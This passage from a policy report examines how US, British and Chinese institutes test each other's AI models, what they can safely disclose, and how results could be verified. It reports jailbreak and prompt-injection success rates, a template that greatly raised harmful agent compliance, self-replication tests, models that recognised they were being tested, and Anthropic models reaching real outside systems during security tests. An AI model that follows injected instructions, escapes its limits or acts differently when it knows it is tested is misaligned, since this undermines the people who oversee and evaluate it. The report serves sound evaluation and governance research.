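These features make the tests more informative but also harder to open to a rival. An attacker would most want a version without safeguards, and China could not send staff into a classified American facility. NIST says the agreements also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which in practice largely means how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones.

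The centre's mandate has the same slant. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of evaluating "U.S. and adversary SI systems" ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). The centre must also look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. It is now called CAISSI, but the tests of Chinese models described below appeared under its earlier name, CAISI.

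Two further voluntary schemes followed in the second half of 2026. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House finished it by the August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests are meant to take place before the models are released publicly, and that companies may decline. The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). A foreign government could not rely on a pass under this framework without knowing what the test was.

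The second scheme could reach the companies' internal records. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that the six (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

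The US government may leave much of this to the industry. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. Washington might accept an auditor hired by a company and working to industry standards, but Beijing would have no obvious reason to trust that auditor's findings.

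Independent evaluators have asked for much deeper access. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls on developers to place outside evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators would have the same access to systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and could speak to staff one to one. They could publish their findings after the company had a limited time to remove sensitive material.

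A senior employee's level of access would let an evaluator learn things that no outside test can reveal, such as whether the company has an undisclosed stronger model. But the evaluator could also learn how the company trains its models. The letter's signatories want evaluators who are independent of the company and have no financial stake in the outcome. A Chinese government evaluator might meet both conditions, but an American company would probably still refuse to grant them this access.

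American access may also be growing less visible. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST lists a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States can test most leading Chinese models without asking, because their developers have published the weights. CAISI has done so repeatedly since 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results.

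In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised CAISI's first such report, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of these were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally. DeepSeek therefore could not see the questions or cut off CAISI's access.

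The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material that agents had to read, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

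The jailbreak figure comes from a test of downloaded weights, which leaves out any filters a company can add when it runs a model on its own servers. Any closed American model that CAISI reached through an interface with such filters would have had an advantage. The figure is still a fair guide to what people get when they download DeepSeek's model, but it may overstate the difference between the two countries' models when their developers host them.

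The political purpose was plain from the announcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that American AI "dominates". CAISI had also compared the models on cost and counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Chinese officials would have good reason to see the evaluation as a comparison of rival products as much as a safety test.

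CAISI's next evaluation showed how quickly a state can test a model whose weights are public. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month, and NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* on 12 December. The model scored 40% on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that the allied tests also used, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On a mathematics competition, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5, at 93.1% to 91.8%.

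NIST called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks. The two models' equal scores on Cybench fit that description, but on the other cyber benchmark the model scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1. The model's responses also agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English.

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is the best example of what a tester can do with a model's weights and no help from its developer. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks, two of which were not public. CAISI had committed to its overall suite in advance so that it could not pick tests by their results.

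To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from all the results, then put ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek's model gives it about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

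NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had reported results that put it level with models about two months old. The choice of tests accounts for the difference. The model scored 90% on a public science benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but only 44% on CAISI's private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI was able to find this gap only because it could run its own questions on the model.

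UK AISI has run similar tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months.

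NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), based on CAISI's own tests, also found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall capabilities similar to those of a model from December 2025. The agreement on Opus 4.6 is more convincing than either institute's result alone because the two set up their tests separately.

Having the weights also lets testers deal with safeguards themselves. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a British task, and the testers tried again. UK AISI explains that anyone who holds a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse, and CAISI warns that users who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. The United States therefore already has the kind of access to these Chinese models that American developers grant their own government by agreement.

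### A test without the weights

The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 came closer to the conditions the United States would face if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July but planned to hold back the weights until 27 July. The American and British institutes tested it together before the weights were due, and their results appeared on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment does not mention any help from Moonshot.

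The institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The estimate was less certain than those for the other models, which drew on results from many more tasks.

Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

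These gaps are too wide for the small number of tasks to explain. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 32% to 24%, is much less certain, though Kimi K3 also got further in the simulated attack, where GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

The American models in this comparison ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, which members of the public cannot arrange. A Chinese institute that repeated the study through the public interfaces would have to test the models with those safeguards on. If an American model scored low, the institute might not be able to tell whether the model lacked the skill or had refused to use it. The United States and the United Kingdom can therefore currently measure the gap between American and Chinese models more accurately than China can.

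### What Chinese testers can reach

Chinese institutes can freely test American open-weight models, and some have. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B could make a separate working copy of themselves. They gave each model a simple agent set-up and told it to copy itself. The American model succeeded in 50% of trials and the Chinese one in 90%. Because the researchers had the weights of both models, they could test them in the same way.

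The strongest American models are closed, and their developers do not offer them in China. OpenAI told developers there that it would block their access to its API from July 2024. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* went further in September 2025. It barred organisations more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China, even if those organisations operate elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

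Chinese researchers have tested closed American models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested some alongside Chinese and open-weight models for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It set "yellow lines" as early warnings of danger and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. None of the models crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

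That finding is weaker evidence for the closed models than for the open ones. A tester who uses a public interface encounters the developer's safeguards, and the developer can change the model or close the account at any time. A researcher can accept these limits, but a government that had promised to limit its own AI in return for an American promise could not let its main source of evidence depend on an account that an American company could close.

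These bans are company policy, so the companies could make exceptions. OpenAI or Anthropic could open an account for a named Chinese institute, limit it to a set of harmless tests, and give it no more access than ordinary customers elsewhere already have. Access to a released model through its public interface is therefore probably the easiest concession for the American side to make. It would help the two sides align their methods, but they would learn little about the models that an agreement would cover.

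Access before release would be a larger step, because it would show a rival country's institute what a developer's next model can do and perhaps when it will appear. Versions without safeguards would be harder still to share, since in the most important tests Chinese government staff would use an American model to write exploits or plan work with pathogens. An American institute that asked for the same access to a closed Chinese model would meet the same objection.

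### Export and secrecy law

American law has placed few limits on model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not restrict open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

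Even if revived, a rule of this kind would mainly affect tests in which a Chinese institute held the weights itself, because someone who queries a model through an interface never receives them.

Other export rules could affect how testers help each other. American staff who shared code and logs with a Chinese institute, as the pilot's teams did with each other, might pass on controlled technology. The rules also restrict Americans' support for Chinese military intelligence. Much would depend on which institute took part, because in 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them goods, software or technology that the rules cover.

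Chinese law is broader and gives officials more discretion. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval. A testing institute is neither, but companies must also pass a security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. The law on state secrets, which China revised in 2024, could cover records of work for the government or the military. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export licence, and added some AI technologies to it in 2020.

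These laws have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights. They would matter more for internal records, because training logs and incident reports could contain personal data, commercial secrets and traces of government work. A company unsure whether it could show them to an American inspector would be wise to refuse until an official had approved the disclosure in writing.

However, the law allows Washington to grant an export licence and Beijing to approve a data transfer. If both governments wanted a joint test, their laws would slow it and shape its design but probably not prevent it. Without their backing, the same laws would give any company or institute a good reason not to take part.

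### When neither side publishes its best models

Open weights have given the United States an advantage, but Chinese developers decide whether to release them. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and claimed that it rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. To examine it, American testers would have to use whatever interface Alibaba offered, much as they did with Kimi K3 before its weights were released.

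Other Chinese developers have begun to delay the release of weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but published its weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after a delay of about the same length, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Z.ai's approach shows that a Chinese company can give chosen outsiders access to a model before publishing its weights, roughly as Anthropic and OpenAI did for the American and British institutes. It does not show whether Z.ai would give a foreign government's institute such access.

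Alibaba's closed model is a single case, and anyone can still download most of the leading Chinese models that CAISI has tested. The United States can get most of what it wants from those downloads, so it currently has little reason to trade for access to Chinese models, and China has little to offer in return for access to American ones. If more Chinese developers followed Alibaba and closed their best models, the two countries' positions would become more alike. Each would have something the other needed, so a trade would make more sense. Both would also find it harder to do without one, because neither could check much by itself.

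An agreement to limit AI would depend most on models that neither side has released. CAISI has tested some of the American ones under voluntary agreements with the companies, which serve American national security. China has no part in those agreements, and the United States can use open weights to examine only the models that Chinese companies have chosen to publish. A developer may also keep its strongest model for internal use and never release it, which would deny outsiders even the late and partial check that a public launch allows. For such models, each government would need access that it cannot get on its own, and no allied exercise has yet shown how one state could get it from another state's developers without their goodwill.

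## Disclosure of tests and results

A joint test requires each side to share some of its work. A tester can disclose its tasks (the questions or challenges it sets, with their answers), its raw outputs (transcripts, logs and code from the runs), its findings (scores and the conclusions drawn from them) and the weaknesses it discovers (specific ways to make the model misbehave, such as a prompt that gets past its refusals). It can share any of these with its partner institute, the developer or the public.

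The table shows what the allied institutes are known to have disclosed about the pilot, the two tests of unreleased models, and the agent exercise.

| | Partner institutes | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Public benchmarks and translated tasks; no record for the private British tasks | No record | Public sets in full; short descriptions of a few British hacking tasks |
| Raw outputs | Code and logs in the pilot; agents' transcripts in 2025 | No record | Short excerpts |
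| Findings | Preliminary findings of the pilot; help with interpretation in the tests of unreleased models | Initial findings before release | Most scores, but no British biology findings |
| Weaknesses | At least one private British attack | No detailed record | How often attacks worked, without the prompts |

"No record" means that the published reports do not mention such a disclosure. The institutes may still have made it in private.

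### The allied record

The pilot was the most open exercise and involved the least sensitive material. The model's weights and all three benchmarks were public, and logs of a model solving school maths problems would not help an attacker. The three teams shared their code and output logs, and the wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes then discussed the preliminary findings. The Network even published Singapore's original, faulty score beside the corrected one. Rivals might find that harder, since admitting an error gives the other side a reason to doubt later results.

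The tests of the two unreleased models covered hacking and biology, and the British institute withheld much more. Of its 47 hacking challenges, 32 were private, written by its own staff and outside experts. US AISI and UK AISI explain that private tasks are less likely to end up in a model's training data and can represent specific ways someone might misuse it. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes eight of the British tasks in a line or so each. One task, for example, was to redirect victims to a chosen address by planting false entries in the directory that computers use to find websites, but the report does not describe how to do it. The British institute also tested the model with 46 of its 115 private requests for help with crimes, which it had developed with suggestions from the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

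The American institute used public benchmarks, so it could publish each model's success rate on each of the 40 Cybench challenges. Readers could catch errors in the American figures by adding up the 40 rows. In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI give o1's score on the British "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. Outsiders cannot work out which figure is right, because the report contains only grouped results and a few named examples for the British tasks.

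Both developers received initial findings before they released their models, but neither public report included UK AISI's biology findings. The two institutes wrote only that UK AISI was not publishing them "at this time". US AISI did publish biology results, but its questions covered practical laboratory research and left out knowledge of biological weapons. The public record therefore has the least information on biological weapons, one of the dangers that governments are best placed to test for.

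In the o1 report, the institutes again withheld the British biology findings and all but a sample of the private hacking tasks. The report also has no section on safeguards. It does not state whether either institute tested them, so the section may be missing because the testing was narrower rather than because the institutes withheld results.

The institutes published how often an attack worked but not the attack itself. The Claude report refers to jailbreaks by labels such as "Known Attack #1". On harmful requests from a public set, that attack got the model to comply 77.8% of the time on the first attempt and with 97.8% of the requests within five attempts. The American institute used its own labels but identified one of its attacks as the same one. British staff had developed it privately for the previous version of the model, starting from a publicly known technique. Both institutes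 therefore had access to at least one attack that neither made public.

In the fraud and data-leakage strand of the agent exercise, the institutes that labelled Singapore's results could see what the agents had done at each step. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, and the rest came from public datasets. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), replaces the models' names with letters, so readers can learn how often agents failed but not whose agents did worst. "Model A" is a larger model with closed weights, and "Model B" is a smaller one with open weights.

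American and Chinese testers could borrow this practice for a joint exercise on testing methods. It would spare both sides a public ranking like the one CAISI produced when it compared American models with DeepSeek's. It would not work for checking compliance with an agreement, because each state would need to know which of the other's models had passed.

The American and British institutes worked together about as closely as any two in the Network, but even they published selectively. The reports do not show how much they shared with each other, or whether American staff saw the British biology findings and the 32 private tasks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that institutes will want to exchange data sets of potentially dangerous responses, and even the date a company plans to start training. If the two institutes exchanged such information,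 they had good reason to keep that out of a public report.

### What disclosure would cost rivals

Tasks on weapons or hacking would be among the riskiest for the United States and China to share. A good test of whether a model can break into a network needs a realistic problem and a way to recognise a correct solution, and a reader can learn from both. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a test with a numerical score also gives anyone who wants to build a dangerous capability a way to measure progress towards it. A state could train its own model on the other side's hacking tasks until the model solved them.

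Disclosing tests becomes riskier as models improve. The British institute grades hacking tasks on a scale that ends with the skills of a "well-resourced nation state". In 2024 its hardest tasks were at expert level, two steps below that. Models have improved a great deal since, and tests that still challenge them must come closer to what a government's own hackers do. The institute's list of relevant skills also includes knowledge of critical national infrastructure, which it did not test in 2024. A realistic infrastructure task might have to describe the defences of a power grid or water system, and few governments would show that to a rival.

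Raw outputs reveal the tester's technique as well as the model's answers. Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability, particularly sensitive. For example, telling a model to think step by step greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A rival that learned a new technique from a transcript could use it to improve its own models. Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, so a large archive of transcripts from a closed model would be valuable even if it revealed no new techniques.

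The institute that receives the transcripts may also pass them on, as the American institute did when it shared o1 transcripts with specialists from the National Security Agency. A Chinese institute would have to assume that American intelligence would see anything it sent, and an American institute would assume the same about China's security services.

Yet the pilot's teams needed each other's code and logs to find out why Singapore's score was low. Rivals could debug on harmless public tasks and then exchange only scores on the sensitive ones. That would reveal less, but neither side could find a fault that affected only the sensitive tests.

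Sharing findings carries little risk when the model is already public. China learned little from CAISI's scores for DeepSeek's open-weight models that Chinese testers could not have measured themselves. Scores for an unreleased model show a rival how far ahead or behind it is, and detailed scores show in which skills. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines what unofficial US–China dialogues can discuss without leaking sensitive information. It distinguishes "unintended capabilities disclosure" from "proliferation", meaning the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Test scores can reveal a country's position without helping anyone build such systems.

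Each side's disclosures help the other at its own expense. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Officials in Beijing can presumably reason the same way about Washington.

Less detailed results would leak less information. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Two governments could similarly fix the level of detail in test results, for instance by reporting only whether a model stayed below a threshold. But such a report would omit the choices about prompts and scoring that moved the pilot's scores by several points, so the state receiving it would have to take more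 on trust.

Sharing weaknesses is dangerous because the recipient can exploit them before the developer has a fix, and sometimes for much longer. British staff had tuned Known Attack #1 on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It worked unchanged on the October version, although its first-attempt success rate fell from 98.7% to 77.8%. Between the same versions, a second attack's first-attempt success rate rose from 25.0% to 35.7%, while a third attack's success rate within 20 attempts fell from 53% to 19%. A government that disclosed a weakness therefore could not predict how long attackers could use it.

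### Findings that protect both sides

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. A finding about AI would be a good candidate for sharing if it also benefited both countries and was simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information.

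Companies and public bodies in the United States and China run some of the same widely used software. If a model under test finds a new flaw in one of these programs, reporting it to the software's maker can protect users in both countries. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the United States has floated the idea of asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. However, an unknown flaw is also useful to both countries' intelligence services, so either government may prefer not to disclose it.

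Dangerous behaviour that appears in many models is easier to discuss. In the agent exercise, both models sometimes showed awareness that they were in a simulation, and some agents carried out a harmful action while warning against doing so in the real world. In English, the testers found at least two cases of such awareness for one model and five for the other. Reporting these cases reveals no knowledge of weapons and little about which country is ahead, but any government that relies on tests needs to know that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

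Bucknall and colleagues sort topics more systematically, by asking whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Of the four areas they assess, they find that rivals can more easily cooperate on writing shared protocols and researching verification mechanisms than on shared infrastructure and evaluation.

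The risk varies widely within these areas. In their view, building a benchmark together is less risky than running a joint test. General testing software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which the pilot used, probably exposes little. They see similarly low risks in evaluating the monitoring systems that developers place around a model. They also mention early work on secure environments that keep test data private. If these became reliable, a state might run its private tasks on a rival's model without handing over the tasks.

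These judgements are based on reasoning rather than measurements of what has leaked from real cooperation, and Bucknall and colleagues did not aim to settle which areas are most suitable. They wrote in early 2025, before the recent gains in models' hacking ability. Those gains have made some evaluations more sensitive, but probably matter little for a shared definition of an AI incident, another topic on their list.

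Another approach starts from what the two countries already agree on. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found overlap on algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. According to a version from the University of Oxford, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, the researchers compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents and set aside topics that the governments would find too sensitive. Their list is a sensible agenda for first talks, but an agreement to limit AI would have to deal with many of the topics they set aside.

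Some Chinese institutions want more disclosure, at least in principle. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and for joint reporting of incidents. Researchers at Chinese institutions, including Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote most of it, with contributions from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei and from foreign experts. The document reports that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It excludes military AI and does not represent any government's position.

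### A weakness in the other side's model

A Chinese institute testing a closed American model through its public interface might find a short template that makes the model carry out hacking requests it would normally refuse. This is realistic, since in 2024 the British institute found that a simple template raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. An American institute that found such a template for a closed Chinese model would face the same choices.

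The institute could keep the template secret without anyone outside knowing, and Chinese security services could use it to get the American model's help with their own operations. But criminals might also find the template and use the model to attack Chinese hospitals and banks.

Sending the template to the developer would probably get the quickest fix. But it would also show the developer how Chinese testers work, and someone could then try the template on Chinese models. The developer might also block the exact wording and leave the underlying weakness in place. The institute would have to test again to find out, and by then the developer might have closed the institute's account, since the leading American companies do not offer their models in China.

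The institute could report through the two governments instead. In September 2026, the governments proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The American government could press the developer to act and protect its own networks in the meantime, but it could also keep the template to use against Chinese models. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited also might not count as an incident.

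If the institute published the success rate without the template, as the allied institutes did, it would warn users without helping attackers. But the developer would have to find the weakness itself, and many Americans would dismiss an unsupported figure from a Chinese state body as propaganda. Publishing the template would prove the claim but give everyone the attack at once.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise used in software security. The finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, waits for an agreed period, often about 90 days, and then publishes. This would suit AI models less well, because developers may not be able to fix a weakness by the deadline. Known Attack #1 still worked on a version of Claude released four months after the one it was built for, although the reports do not state whether Anthropic knew about the attack in the meantime. The developer of an open-weight model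 could not repair copies that people had already downloaded.

The choice between telling the developer and staying silent can be written as a comparison. Let h be the harm to the finder's own country that a fix would prevent, and p the chance that telling the developer leads to one. Let r be the value of the reports the finder expects to receive in return, v the value of keeping the weakness for its own use, and m the cost of revealing its methods. Telling the developer is worthwhile if

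ph + r > v + m.

For an ally, v and m are small and r is substantial, so disclosure is usually an easy choice. For a rival, v and m may be large, and r depends on a promise the other side may not keep. The finder can lower m by testing and repairing its own country's models before disclosing, and a standing agreement to exchange reports would raise r. Neither step would help much if the weakness affects only the rival's models and criminals are unlikely to find it. In that case h is small and v is large, so the finder will probably not disclose the weakness.

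## Whether the result can be believed

Even if the United States and China agreed on what to share about a joint test, each would still have to decide whether to believe what it received. As rivals, they would want proof of three things the allied institutes could assume: that a surprising score came from an honest mistake, that the developer had provided the right model, and that the model had performed as well as it could.

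### Error or manipulation

When Singapore's score in the pilot was 6.5 points lower than the American one, the teams shared their code and logs with each other and found an unintentional error. No team had anything to gain from a low score, so they could immediately look for a mistake.

If an agreement set a limit on hacking ability, and American and Chinese institutes both tested a Chinese model, no one could tell from the scores alone why the Chinese institute's was lower. The Chinese institute might have made the same mistake as Singapore's team, or deliberately chosen settings that would hold the model back. The American institute might also have counted doubtful answers as successes to push the model over the limit.

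How strongly such a gap suggests manipulation depends on how often honest testers produce one. If a gap of this size appeared in 30% of honest tests and 60% of manipulated ones, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it would double the odds of manipulation. A government that had put the chance of manipulation at 1% should raise it to about 2%, and one that had put it at 50% should raise it to about 67%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but their estimates would be further apart than before.

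Even honest testers often seem to get different results. Singapore and South Korea designed their tasks together, but their results still differed from each other far more than the pilot's did.

Opening the records can expose errors that nobody suspected. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had turned up three incidents in which its models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, and the company noticed only in August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

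A rival that learned of the fourth incident from another source might well have assumed a cover-up. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of this kind, outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Rivals could settle many disputes about an open-weight model without trusting each other, because each side could run the other's code on its own copy of the weights and check whether it got the same score. With a closed model, the logs come from the developer's servers, and repeating the test means relying again on the developer, whose honesty is in question.

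High scores are also easier to check than low ones. A model that breaks into a test computer leaves a series of commands that anyone can replay, while a failed attempt does not show that the model was unable to break in. Under an agreement to limit AI, low scores would matter most, because a developer would use them to show that its model was within the limit.

### Whether it is the same model

A tester who queries a closed model sends text to the developer's server. Software there may add instructions to the question. It then selects which model will answer and sets how much computing time that model uses. It may also filter the answer before returning the final text, which is all the tester sees.

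A developer could make a change at any of these stages. It could send the tester's questions to a weaker model, or to a copy trained to lack a certain skill. It could keep the right model but compress it or add a hidden instruction. It could supply the right model for the test and replace it the following week. Some of these changes also happen for innocent reasons, since companies update their models and compress them to save money.

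Friendly evaluators also face the problem of confirming that the model they tested is the one released. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit each model to an outside auditor at least a week before release, but acknowledges that this check is "a nontrivial problem".

Several methods could help, but they prove different things.

| Method | What it can prove | What it needs | State in late 2026 |
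|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Inspectors who can reach the file in use | Long-established |
| Signed log, with some answers recomputed | The sampled answers came from the declared model | The weights, on a machine both sides trust | Prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular answer came from a particular set of weights | Much extra computing power, and sound proof software | Working prototype |
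| Secure hardware | A chip has loaded the expected software and model | Trust in the chip's designer, and protection from tampering | Available, but poorly suited to the largest models |

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of parameters gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Inspectors could record the hash of the weights they tested and later compute it again in the developer's data centre. A match would show that the weights had not changed, and the hash would reveal nothing useful about them. But a developer could report the hash of one model while running another, so inspectors would have to confirm that the file they hashed was the one the machines load.

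The developer's server keeps a signed log of individual answers. It records each question and answer with the hash of the declared model, then signs the record with a digital key. The developer cannot later alter an entry without breaking the signature, but it could have signed a false entry. To detect false entries, a checker reruns a random sample of the questions on the declared model. If another model had written 5% of the answers, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one of them. If it had written only 1%, the chance would be 63%. A developer might substitute a model only for the few most dangerous questions, so the checker should rerun all of those.

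Recomputing an answer is harder than it sounds, because the same model can give slightly different results on different runs. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May. One reason for the differences, it explains, is that graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. One speaker presented a prototype that overcomes such problems.

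*TOPLOC* offers another way around them. As the model writes, the method stores small fingerprints of its internal calculations, which a checker can compare with its own using a fraction of the original computation. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of chip. A government that had years to study the method might find changes that these tests did not include.

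The checker in such schemes still needs the weights, which the developer of a closed model would not hand to a rival. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then answers the tester's question as usual and computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer, which the tester can check on an ordinary computer.

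Until recently this took far too much computation. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still put the best such proofs at thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model, citing work from 2024. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues also judged existing proof systems too computationally demanding to be practical in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

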